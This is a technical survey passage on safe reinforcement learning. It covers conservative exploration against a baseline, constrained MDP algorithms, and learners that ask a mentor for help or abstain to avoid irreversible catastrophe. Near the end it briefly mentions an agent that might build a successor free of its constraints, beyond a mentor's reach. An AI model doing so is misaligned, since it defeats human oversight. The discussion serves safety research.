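$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \;\Big|\; \pi_1,\dots,\pi_t\Big]\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \;\Big|\; \pi_b \text{ throughout}\Big].$$

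Here $r_i$ is the reward in step $i$, $\pi_b$ is the baseline, and both sides start from the same state. The right side is based on a shop that never experimented, while the left side includes days when the shop followed the baseline but started with the shelves as an experiment had left them.

### Paying for each change of policy

The CUCRL2 algorithm runs each policy for a stretch of steps, checking the condition before each stretch. It counts the reward from $n$ steps as $n$ times a lower confidence bound on the policy's long-run average reward, minus the most total reward the policy could lose by starting in an unfavourable state. The learner does not know how long a stretch will last, so it limits each stretch to at most one step longer than the previous one and assumes the worst possible length in the check.

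The start-up charge applies to the baseline too. Garcelon and colleagues tested the method on an inventory problem in which the baseline earns 0.565 per step in the long run and has a charge of 0.651. Under a 10% limit, each baseline step adds 0.0565 to the budget, so every baseline stretch needs 12 steps to offset the charge.

Over $T$ steps, CUCRL2 has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, the same as its unconstrained counterpart. However, the time it spends on the baseline can also grow as $\sqrt{T}$, whereas in a bandit it hardly grows. One reason is that the number of stretches grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and each adds its own penalty.

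The proof assumes that every policy can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time, so no experiment can permanently keep the learner from reaching good states. The bound on baseline use depends on the longest of these expected times, which can be very large. Garcelon and colleagues left open whether this dependence is unavoidable or a weakness of their method.

In the inventory test, a store with room for six items ran for 70,000 steps, and the results were averaged over 100 runs. CUCRL2 never broke the condition, while the unconstrained algorithm often did during the first 15,000 steps, especially when the limit was tight. The tested version of CUCRL2 re-evaluated its old policies as data came in, which gives a better estimate of the budget, but the proof does not cover this re-evaluation.

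### Episodes that start afresh

The problem is much easier if someone refills the shop's shelves every Sunday, whatever happened during the week. Most of the theory similarly assumes that every episode lasts $H$ steps and begins in the same state, so the effects of an experiment end with the episode. A baseline episode therefore always adds to the budget, as a default round does in a bandit. Garcelon and colleagues showed that the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

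Yang, Wu and colleagues' reduction framework, which gave the improved lower bound for bandits, also covers this case. Suppose the learner may fall short of the baseline by $\kappa$ per episode on average, and the baseline itself earns $\Delta_0$ less than the best policy. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes, the regret is of the order of

$$\sqrt{H^3SAT}+\frac{H^3SA\,\Delta_0}{\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0)},$$

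ignoring logarithms, and they proved a lower bound of the same form. The first term is the price of learning without any floor. The floor adds only the second term, which does not grow with $T$.

This floor still lets good episodes offset bad ones. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, required the expected reward to stay above the floor in every episode, so the learner can't carry a surplus forward. At first, their algorithm, StepMix, explores only in the later part of an episode. It considers policies that follow the baseline for some steps and then switch to the optimistic policy, the one that looks best if every uncertainty resolves favourably. It computes a lower confidence bound on the total reward for each switching point and looks for the earliest switch that is still safe.

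Suppose the floor is 2.2. The policy that switches after step 2 has a lower bound of 2.4, so it is safe, but the one that switches after step 1 has a lower bound of 1.9, so it might not be safe. The two policies differ only in what they do at step 2. StepMix therefore randomises at that step, following the baseline with probability 0.6 and the optimistic policy with probability 0.4. The mixture's lower bound is 0.6 × 2.4 + 0.4 × 1.9 = 2.2, which meets the floor.

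The regret is again $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ plus a term that does not grow with $T$, but that term now contains $\Delta_0/\kappa^2$. It differs from the earlier lower bound by a factor of $1+\Delta_0/\kappa$, which Li and colleagues describe as a small constant but which is 11 if the baseline falls short of the best policy by 1 and the permitted loss is 0.1. The ability to save therefore helps here too, though much less than in the bandit problems with a separate cost, where losing that ability multiplied the main term.

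The best policy earns at least as much as the baseline, so it lies at least $\kappa$ above the floor. Once the learner's estimates are accurate to within $\kappa$, the optimistic policy passes the check and the learner no longer needs the baseline. When harm is instead a separate quantity from reward, the best permitted policy often lies exactly at the limit, and no finite amount of data can prove that it is safe.

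A company may have records of how its staff used to act but no explicit policy to give the learner. Li and colleagues showed that the learner can extract a baseline from such records, but it needs on the order of $H^5SA/\kappa^2$ recorded episodes, where $\kappa$ is now half the distance between the old behaviour and the floor. In a toy problem with five states and three steps per episode, 5,000 to 8,000 records were enough.

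### Zero violation from a known safe policy

Suppose a learner in a constrained Markov decision process with cost limit $\tau$ starts with a safe policy whose expected cost is at most $b$. The learner's safety margin is then $d=\tau-b$.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm, OptPess-LP, runs the safe policy until it has enough data for its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost to fall below the midpoint between $b$ and $\tau$, which is 8 when $b=6$ and $\tau=10$. It then runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. With high probability, no episode's expected cost exceeds the limit, and regret is of order $\sqrt{T}/d$ plus a term of order $1/d^2$ when $d$ is at most 1. DOPE, the method that Wachi and colleagues singled out for its guarantee during training, has a regret bound that grows more slowly with the number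 of states.

These methods can be slow to leave the baseline. Li and colleagues compared them with StepMix on a problem with four states and two actions, treating lost reward as the cost. OptPess-LP never left the baseline. DOPE left it before StepMix did but explored less efficiently and had much higher regret.

### Tossing a coin for each episode

Stradi and colleagues' algorithm, S-OPS, can run a new policy from the first episode, before there is any evidence that the policy is safe. It also allows an adversary to change the objective between episodes, as long as the costs keep the same distribution. Each episode goes as follows:

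1. The learner finds all policies that might be safe, meaning those that would stay within the limit if every cost were as low as the data allow.
2. From these, it picks a new policy $\hat\pi$, moving gradually towards policies that would have done well in past episodes.
3. It computes a pessimistic bound $w$ on the expected cost of $\hat\pi$. For this it assumes that every action costs as much as the data allow and that $\hat\pi$ takes the costly actions as often as the data allow. Each step costs at most 1, so $w$ never exceeds $H$.
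4. If $w\le\tau$, it runs $\hat\pi$. Otherwise it tosses a biased coin and runs the baseline with probability
$$\lambda=\frac{w-\tau}{w-b},$$
and $\hat\pi$ with probability $1-\lambda$.
5. It follows the chosen policy for the whole episode and updates its estimates.

If there are several limits, the learner computes $\lambda$ for each and uses the largest.

Suppose the limit is 10, the baseline costs 6 and the pessimistic bound for the new policy is 18. Then $\lambda=(18-10)/(18-6)=2/3$, and the expected cost of the episode is at most 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 18 = 10, which is the limit. As the learner collects data, $w$ falls and the new policy runs more often. The table shows the probability of running the baseline in episodes of 20 steps, for this baseline and for one that costs 9.

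| Pessimistic cost of the new policy | 20 | 18 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline costs 6 (margin 4) | 71% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Baseline costs 9 (margin 1) | 91% | 89% | 80% | 67% | 0% |

With the smaller margin, the new policy initially runs in only about one in eleven episodes, so the learner collects data on it much more slowly.

The limit holds on average over the coin toss. When the coin picks the new policy, that episode may have an expected cost of 18, and its actual cost may be higher still by chance. Suppose the bound of 18 is accurate and the learner repeats this mixture for 300 episodes. About 100 of them run the new policy and exceed the limit by an average of 8 each, or about 800 in total. The violation still counts as zero in the theory, because each episode's expected cost is calculated before the toss. Averaging in this way is reasonable for a factory's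 emissions, but a patient who receives the riskier treatment gets no benefit from the safer one that the coin might have picked. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in EpsMix, a variant of StepMix that tosses its coin once at the start of each episode.

### What a thin margin costs

The original analysis of S-OPS gave a regret of order $\sqrt{T}/d^2$ for margins up to 1. In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, improved this to $\sqrt{T}/d$ without changing the algorithm's basic rule. Rearranging the formula for $\lambda$ gives

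$$\lambda\,(\tau-b)=(1-\lambda)\,(w-\tau).$$

In the example, both sides are 8/3. The right side is the new policy's apparent excess, weighted by the probability of running it. Running the policy also produces the data that reduce this excess, so the sum of the right side over all episodes grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. Dividing this sum by the margin gives the expected number of baseline episodes. The earlier proof replaced the probability of running the new policy with its smallest possible value, which added an unnecessary factor of $1/d$.

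A factor of $1/d$ is still large if the only policy known to be safe is barely safe, but an untried policy may be much safer. Let $\rho$ be the largest margin that any policy achieves, known as the Slater margin. Zuo and Stradi's new algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a policy with a margin of at least $\rho/2$ and then runs S-OPS with that policy as the baseline.

The learner does not know $\rho$, so it keeps an optimistic estimate, the largest margin consistent with the data so far. It takes the policy that would achieve this margin and computes a pessimistic estimate of that policy's true margin. The search ends when either the pessimistic estimate or the original baseline's margin is at least half the optimistic estimate. Until then, the learner mixes each candidate policy with the original baseline using the coin rule, which keeps the expected cost within the limit.

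The resulting regret is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho}+\frac{1}{d\rho},$$

ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem. With $d=0.01$, $\rho=0.1$ and a million episodes, S-OPS has a bound of 100,000 and MA-OPS one of 10,000 + 1,000. The search accounts for the 1,000. It lasts about that many episodes, of which roughly $1/\rho^2=100$ run a candidate policy and the rest run the baseline.

The omitted factors can be much larger than one would expect from these numbers. The full bound on the search's length is of order $H^4S^2A/(d\rho)$. For a tiny problem with 20 steps, five states, four actions, $d=1$ and $\rho=5$, that is 3.2 million episodes before constants and logarithms. The search may end much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

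### Why no safe learner can do better

Zuo and Stradi also proved that, for margins up to 1/8 and long enough runs, any algorithm that respects the limit in every episode has regret of at least this order on some problem. The two terms come from different difficulties.

For the first term, suppose the most rewarding action costs exactly the limit in one possible world and $1/\sqrt{T}$ more in another. $T$ episodes of data cannot reliably distinguish the two. To be safe in the second world, the learner has to play a less rewarding action with margin $\rho$ in each episode with probability about $1/(\rho\sqrt{T})$. In the first world this precaution is unnecessary, and the lost reward adds up to about $\sqrt{T}/\rho$ over $T$ episodes. With a million episodes and $\rho=0.1$, the learner plays the less rewarding action 1% of the time, or 10,000 times.

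The second term comes from the start of learning. Suppose two actions look promising. One is safe with margin $\rho$ and the other breaks the limit by a similar amount, but the learner does not know which is which. Starting from a baseline with margin $d$, it can try them with a total probability of only about $d/\rho$. Each trial yields information of order $\rho^2$, so an episode yields about $d\rho$ on average. The learner therefore needs about $1/(d\rho)$ episodes to tell the actions apart, and it loses reward on the baseline in the meantime.

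Allowing a little harm does not remove the first of these drawbacks. Stradi and colleagues had already shown that this drawback applies to any algorithm whose total positive violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

### When nobody knows a safe policy

If a safe policy exists but the learner has to find it, some violation is generally unavoidable, but it can eventually stop. Stradi and colleagues' third algorithm, CV-OPS, first searches for a safe policy, ignoring reward, and then runs S-OPS using what it found.

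The search works as a game between two learning algorithms. One chooses policies, and the other puts the most weight on whichever constraint those policies break the most, which pushes the first towards policies that satisfy all the constraints. The search stops when the policies' accumulated margin clearly exceeds what chance or the algorithms' errors could explain. The new baseline is a random draw from all the policies tried so far. With high probability, its estimated margin is at least $\rho/2$ and no larger than its true margin, so the coin rule is safe from then on.

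All the harm that the theory counts therefore falls within the search, which lasts at most on the order of $1/\rho^4$ episodes. An episode of $H$ steps can add at most $H$ to the positive violation, so the total is at most on the order of $H/\rho^4$. Neither bound grows with $T$. The algorithm does not require $\rho$ as an input, but anyone who has to approve its use in advance needs a lower bound on $\rho$ to calculate a limit on the burn-in harm.

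Because this figure scales with $1/\rho^4$, halving $\rho$ multiplies it by 16. The figure is probably too pessimistic. The accumulated margin grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and the uncertainty grows roughly as the square root of that number, so the margin should overtake the uncertainty after about $1/\rho^2$ episodes. Stradi and colleagues note that they could prove this rate if the algorithm that chooses policies had an error bound without a logarithmic factor.

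The constants matter even more. With episodes of 20 steps, $\rho=5$ and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the bound on the length of the search is about 235 million episodes, even without the two learning algorithms' own constants. With the second power in place of the fourth, it would be about 15,000. So the burn-in harm has a calculable limit, but for now that limit is far too high to be useful in practice.

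A learner can instead run policies that *might* be safe, without mixing in a safe one, as Stradi and colleagues' SV-OPS does. The excess in each episode is then at most the learner's uncertainty about the cost, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$ by episode $t$, so the total positive violation grows as $\sqrt{T}$. SV-OPS requires only that some policy meets the limit, even with no margin. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, obtained the same growth rates with WC-OPS, which also has guarantees for constraints that change over time.

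### Why penalties swing back and forth

The methods described so far solve a constrained optimisation problem in every episode, which is slow when there are many states. Practical systems more often use primal-dual methods, which subtract a penalty from the reward and alternate between adjusting the policy and adjusting the penalty. These are the penalty methods whose oscillations lead to error cancellations.

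In the earlier example, the driver chooses between a fast route with an expected cost of 2 and a slow one with none, under a limit of 1. If the fast route earns the driver 1 more in reward, it is the better choice while the penalty per unit of cost is below 0.5. The penalty starts at zero, rises by 0.2 for each unit of cost above the limit and falls by 0.2 for each unit below it. The driver takes the fast route three times, which raises the penalty to 0.6. The slow route is now better, and one trip on it lowers the penalty to 0.4. The fast route is then better again, another trip on it returns the penalty to 0.6, and the driver keeps alternating between the two routes forever.

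On average, these trips are half fast and half slow, which matches the best permitted policy. But the learner never adopts that policy, and every second trip exceeds the limit by 1. At a penalty of 0.5, both routes are equally attractive, so the learner has no reason to prefer the even mixture. Real primal-dual methods change the policy gradually instead of jumping between extremes, but they can still overshoot because the penalty keeps rising until the cost falls back below the limit.

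The guarantee for such a method may therefore apply only to the average of its policies. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, the learner returns a policy drawn at random from all those it used in training. To make this mixture nearly optimal with zero violation, the learner needs about $H^2/\rho^2$ times as many episodes as when it may exceed the limit slightly. With $H=5$ steps and $\rho=0.5$, it needs a hundred times as many. The training episodes may still have broken the limit, because the zero-violation guarantee applies to the returned mixture.

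Müller and colleagues made the policies themselves settle by adding two terms to the objective, a technique called regularization. One term is a bonus for randomness, which makes the driver's share of fast trips change smoothly with the penalty. The other pulls the penalty towards zero, which damps its swings. They used this technique to prove the first sublinear bound on positive violation for an efficient primal-dual method.

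However, regularization changes where the learner settles. Its pull on the penalty leaves an excess cost equal to the regularization strength times the penalty. In the driving example, a strength of 0.1 leaves a permanent excess of about 0.05 per trip. Weaker regularization reduces this excess but lets the swings last longer. The resulting bound on violation is of order $T^{0.93}$, or about 380,000 for a million episodes, which is not much better than breaking the limit every time.

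### A margin that shrinks

FlexDOME, an algorithm by Zuo and colleagues, addresses this problem by having the learner treat the limit as stricter by a safety margin in each episode $t$. The margin and the strength of the regularization both shrink in proportion to $t^{-1/6}$, ignoring logarithms, so each falls by a factor of ten over the first million episodes.

Liu and colleagues had already used a shrinking margin in a primal-dual method called OptPess-PrimalDual, which needs to know the cost of some safe policy but not the policy itself. Their margins together offset the total excess, which keeps the *net* violation bounded. FlexDOME limits the positive violation, so its margin has to cover the errors in each late episode separately. Zuo and colleagues worked out how fast each source of error shrinks and chose a margin that shrinks no faster than any of them. After the early episodes,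 the margin covers the errors, so the positive violation stays constant up to logarithmic factors.

The margin also reduces reward in every episode. Adding up $t^{-1/6}$ over $T$ episodes gives a regret of order $T^{5/6}$, which is 100,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$. Zuo and colleagues argue that changing the decay rates cannot reduce this to $\sqrt{T}$ within their framework. In return, the policy in use at any late stage is both safe and nearly optimal, so there is no need to average over earlier policies.

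The constant can be large here too. In the early episodes, the margin may be larger than any policy can achieve, and the proof then assumes the worst possible violation in each of those episodes. This phase lasts for at least on the order of $H^9$ episodes, and $H^9$ is about two million when episodes have only five steps. FlexDOME doesn't need a safe policy, but it needs a lower bound on $\rho$ to set the range of its penalty.

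The experiments used random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps, and averaged five runs. FlexDOME's violation stayed close to zero in each episode, and its total levelled off. An ordinary primal-dual method and an earlier regularized one both oscillated, and their total violations kept growing. FlexDOME also oscillated when Zuo and colleagues removed its regularization. But they had multiplied the margin by 0.00001 because the theoretical one was too cautious, so the tests support the general design but not the margin that the theorem requires.

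### The current bounds side by side

The table gives the growth rates for margins of at most 1, leaving out logarithms, constants and the size of the problem. The last column gives their values for a million episodes with $d=0.01$ and $\rho=0.1$. DOPE+ is a later version of DOPE.

| Method | Safe policy known at the start? | Positive violation | Regret | Example: violation; regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
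| OptPess-LP, DOPE+ | yes, with margin $d$ | 0 | $\sqrt{T}/d+1/d^2$ | 0; 110,000 |
| S-OPS | yes, with margin $d$ | 0 | $\sqrt{T}/d$ | 0; 100,000 |
| MA-OPS | yes, with margin $d$ | 0 | $\sqrt{T}/\rho+1/(d\rho)$ | 0; 11,000 |
| CV-OPS | no | $1/\rho^4$ | $\sqrt{T}/\rho^2+1/\rho^4$ | 10,000; 110,000 |
| SV-OPS, WC-OPS | no | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000; 1,000 |
| Müller and colleagues | no | $T^{0.93}$ | $T^{0.93}$ | 380,000; 380,000 |
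| FlexDOME | no | near-constant | $T^{5/6}$ | not calculable from the rate; 100,000 |

The last two rows use a stricter measure of regret, in which episodes that beat the best permitted policy by breaking the limit do not offset episodes that do worse than that policy.

A bound that grows with the length of the run can stay below a constant one for a long time. In the example, the bound on violation for CV-OPS is a constant 10,000, while the bound for WC-OPS grows but is only 1,000 after a million episodes. The two bounds are equal at 100 million episodes. If the search in CV-OPS took only $1/\rho^2$ episodes, they would be equal at 10,000 episodes.

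## What if a single mistake cannot be undone?

Zonlex had to run its old page for only nine rounds before it could try a new one, because a new page could at worst earn nothing. If a trial could also lose 1,000 units, the same rule would require about 20,000 rounds on the old page. With no limit on the loss, no number of rounds would be enough. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that methods with a safe fallback generally assume that each step's harm is bounded and that the fallback has a known safety margin. In S-OPS, for example, the probability of running the baseline approaches 1 as the new policy's worst-case cost grows, so the learner almost never tries anything new.

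A harm budget that the learner can replenish also assumes that the learner will be able to continue, but a bankrupt company cannot earn its losses back. When harm is irreparable, we need to limit the chance that it ever happens. As in the earlier example, a 1% risk per trial becomes 63% over 100 trials. To keep the total near 1%, each trial can carry a risk of only about 0.01%. Steadily reducing the risk may not be enough either. If a learner's risk in round $t$ is $1/(t+1)$, its chance of surviving 100 rounds is only 1 in 101.

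### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". The learner chooses between two actions. One leads to a state with a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other to a state with a reward of 0. The learner cannot know beforehand which action is which, and once it finds out, it cannot leave the state it is in.

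The theory in the previous section avoids this problem by assuming resets or a way back to good states. Some definitions of regret avoid it less obviously, by comparing the learner only with the best it could still do from the states it reached. A learner in Hell then incurs no regret, since all actions there are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner with a mentor who starts in the same state and chooses their own actions. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner ends up in Hell, the regret over $T$ rounds is $T-1$.

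### Asking a mentor

A mentor is an overseer whom the learner can ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) first studied the goal of avoiding catastrophe without considering any other reward. In each round, the learner sees an input $x_t$, such as a patient's scan. It either chooses an action $y_t$ itself or asks the mentor and takes the action that the mentor recommends. Let $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ be the probability that the action causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through all $T$ rounds is the product of these probabilities, and the learner's regret is

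$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The learner never observes $\mu_t$, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

Plaut and colleagues want the *total* regret to go to zero as the planned run gets longer, whereas ordinary sublinear regret only requires the average regret per round to go to zero. The total can shrink because the learner knows the length of the run and can be more careful in a longer one. They also want the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to go to zero, so that it eventually needs little supervision.

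To avoid asking the mentor every time, the learner must be able to apply an old answer to a new input. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's action for input $x'$ on input $x$ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$, a constant times the distance between the two inputs. They call this local generalization. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the assumption may fail when the description of each spot records only its size, and the learner then needs a description that places the two spots far apart.

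### Small risks that add up

Similarity alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of requests grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the learner is almost certain to cause one.

The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many sections and picks the safe action in each by a coin toss, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The wrong action carries no risk at the edges of a section and a small risk in the middle. Suppose there are a million rounds, 1,000 requests, 31,623 sections and $L=1$. The learner has to guess in the roughly 97% of sections it never asks about. Each wrong guess has at most a 1-in-63,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the learner makes about 484,000 of them, so it has only a 2% chance of avoiding a catastrophe throughout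 the run.

A learner can do better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Suppose the mentor operates whenever a spot is larger than some cutoff. If the mentor operates on a 5 mm spot, the learner knows that the mentor would also operate on every larger spot. The class must have a finite VC dimension, and the inputs must not be too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. If an adversary picks the inputs, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. The learner still needs local generalization, because no algorithm can avoid every mistake, and without local generalization any mistake could be fatal.

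### How the learner decides when to ask

The algorithm adds a check for unfamiliar inputs to a standard method called Hedge, which keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. Each round goes as follows:

1. Hedge draws a policy at random according to the weights, and that policy proposes an action.
2. The learner searches its stored inputs for those where the mentor chose the same action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
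3. If this distance is above a threshold, the learner asks the mentor, takes the recommended action and stores the input with the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The learner also asks in a small, randomly chosen share of rounds and lowers the weight of any policy that disagrees with the answer. Hedge limits the number of wrong actions this way, and the distance check limits the risk each one adds.

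In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues set the threshold and the random share so that the number of requests grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. If $n=1$, $L=1$ and there are a million rounds, the learner makes about 32,000 requests and takes about 32 wrong actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. The threshold is 0.001, so the wrong actions add at most 32 × 0.001, or about 3%, to the chance of a catastrophe. But the omitted logarithm is about ten, which raises this to about a third, so the bound gives strong protection only in much longer runs.

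The number of requests also rises steeply with the number of dimensions, because the learner needs examples from every part of the space. The table again leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Requests in a million rounds | Rounds until only 1% need a request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 100,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 316,000 | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 534,000 | $10^{44}$ |

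With ten dimensions, the learner asks for help on half of the first million inputs, and no real system will run for $10^{44}$ rounds. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that these rates are barely sublinear when $n$ is large. They suggest giving the learner data in advance so it does not have to cover the whole space with requests.

### From survival to reward

Their main result extends the guarantee to Markov decision processes with irreversible changes, no resets and infinitely many states. The learner now has to earn reward as well as survive, but the algorithm is the same. Plaut and colleagues proved that its regret is at most $T+1$ times the bound on added risk from the simpler problem. A wrong action can lead to worse states than the mentor would have reached, but the reward per round is at most 1, so the resulting loss is at most about $T$. In the example, an added risk of 3% over a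 million rounds becomes an expected loss of about 32,000. The average loss per round still goes to zero as runs get longer.

Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier guarantee of this kind for infinitely many states. The guarantee is only that the learner will do nearly as well as the mentor. They note that an earlier method, from Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), can approach the best possible reward even with an imperfect mentor. That method requires a finite number of states and a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

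The weakest assumption is probably that the learner can measure similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a test in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the system learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the system jumped over it and kept going. They tested several rules for when the system should hand over to a mentor. Handing over when the system's preferred action had a low probability worked fairly well, and so did handing over with a fixed probability at each step. More sophisticated detectors did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to hand over.

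### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut replaced the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the learner sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits, which means following a policy it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The learner sees the result only if it commits, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

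In place of the mentor, Liaw and Plaut assume that committing is known to be beneficial at one fully familiar input, and that the reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Committing at distance $r$ from the familiar input can then lose at most $Lr$. The algorithm defines a trusted region of radius $\ln T$ around that input and divides it into small cubes. It always abstains outside the region and commits inside it, except in cubes where the data make even the most favourable estimate of the reward negative.

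With a million rounds and $L=1$, the radius is about 14, so a single mistake costs at most about 14. The algorithm allows mistakes of this size because it could not learn otherwise. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, its expected regret is of the order of

$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\,\bar\nu(\ln T),$$

where $\bar\nu(\ln T)$ is the share of inputs that fall outside the trusted region. The first term is the price of learning inside the region, and the second is the reward lost by abstaining outside it. Both grow more slowly than $T$, though not by much. In one dimension and without constants, the first term is 1.9 million for a million rounds, while a learner that always abstained would lose at most one million. The bound is better than that only after about 25 million rounds.

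Liaw and Plaut also proved that some caution is necessary. Suppose very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite, and the reward for committing is 1 minus $L$ times the distance. Any algorithm that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before committing does not help, and neither does committing with only a fixed probability. Standard bandit algorithms fail here because they start by trying every action.

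Their other negative result shows that caution sometimes can't help either. Suppose in a run of $T$ rounds every input is at distance $T$ from the familiar one. Committing might always give a reward of 1, or it might give $1-LT$. With 1,000 rounds and $L=1$, the learner can find out which is true only by risking a loss of 999, about as much as it could gain in the whole run. If it never commits, it may miss a reward of 1 in every round. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in this case, and Liaw and Plaut recommend abstaining throughout.

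In the model, a catastrophe is a very large loss, so any single loss becomes relatively small over a long enough run. The model has no equivalent of Hell, a state the learner can never leave. The learner also needs to know $L$ and the amount of noise in the rewards.

Abstention can be easy to add to existing systems. Plaut describes a test of twelve language models on 144 simulated tasks that involved using software tools. When the researchers added instructions to quit in specified risky situations, average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by 0.03, both on a scale from 0 to 3. The test did not establish whether the option to quit caused the improvement in safety or whether any safety reminder would have worked as well.

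### Golden Handcuffs

The methods above measure familiarity as distance. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use the agent's own expectations instead. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could generate, gives more weight to shorter programs and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. In their version, the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. An agent that has always earned between 0 and 1 therefore expects that trying anything new could gain it little but lose it a great deal.

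The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to $-1$ or below. This value is an average of future rewards, weighted toward the near future. Suppose $L$ is 999 and the agent assigns probability $p$ to getting $-999$ in every step from now on. Its predicted value is then at most $1-1{,}000p$, so it hands over control by the time $p$ reaches 0.2%.

New kinds of events raise $p$. Some of the environments in the agent's model match everything it has seen so far but pay $-L$ forever once a certain event $E$ has occurred. Until $E$ occurs for the first time, no observation can count against them. The simpler $E$ is to describe, the more weight these environments have. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if

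$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the agent's own reward-maximising policy never causes $E$ before a mentor does. Here $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell from the agent's history whether $E$ has just occurred, and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $E$.

If we ignore $C$, $L$ must be about a million for an event that takes 20 bits to describe, and about a trillion for one that takes 40 bits. A program that recognises a real disaster would probably be much longer. A large $L$ also makes the agent more dependent on its mentors, because Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on the expected number of safety handovers is finite but proportional to $L$. With an $L$ of a million, a discount factor of 0.99 and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound is about 7 billion steps.

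The agent also hands over to its mentors at random times so that it can learn from them. The probability of this at step $t$ is $t^{-1/3}$, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent's expected future reward is eventually close to or above the best mentor's at almost every step. The number of exceptions over $T$ steps grows slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$.

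The safety result guarantees only that a mentor will be the first to cause $E$. It prevents a disaster only if mentors never cause one, and it weakens each time they do. If $L$ is 1,000 times the required minimum, the agent's own policy may cause $E$ from about the 37th occurrence onwards. Ebtekar and Cohen add that a mentor takes over in a situation that other policies created, so it is an open question how often mentors can be safe in this sense.

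They also note that the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve a beneficial result that its mentors could not. It might also build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

Any real system would have to approximate AIXI's predictions. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, found that an approximate agent still hands over at the right moments if the error in its predicted value is smaller than the distance to the threshold, and that a more cautious threshold can ensure that it never misses a handover. But a small average error in training allows a large error in situations that were rare in training, and new dangers are rare by definition. A large $L$ makes this worse. With $L=999$, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the probability of the worst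 outcome shifts the predicted value by 1. The approximation can also change what the agent does while it is in control. Suwandi gives an example in which the approximate agent makes the same handover decisions as the ideal one but does not avoid the bad event that the ideal one avoids.

### Does a safe mentor assume the problem away?

Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept that their guarantee is only as good as the mentor. If the mentor is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually, the learner can have zero regret and still cause one. They say that any high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better to avoid the application. Hospitals and self-driving car companies already have doctors and backup drivers who could do the job. Like García and Fernández, Ebtekar and Cohen argue that a learner in an unknown environment needs some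 outside guidance. They also require less of the mentor than some other forms of oversight do, because the mentor has to know one safe action in each situation but does not have to recognise every dangerous one.

These replies are reasonable. Constant supervision by a safe mentor would already keep the learner safe, but the theorems show that the learner can be almost as safe with less and less supervision. The reduction in supervision is small, however, when inputs have many dimensions.

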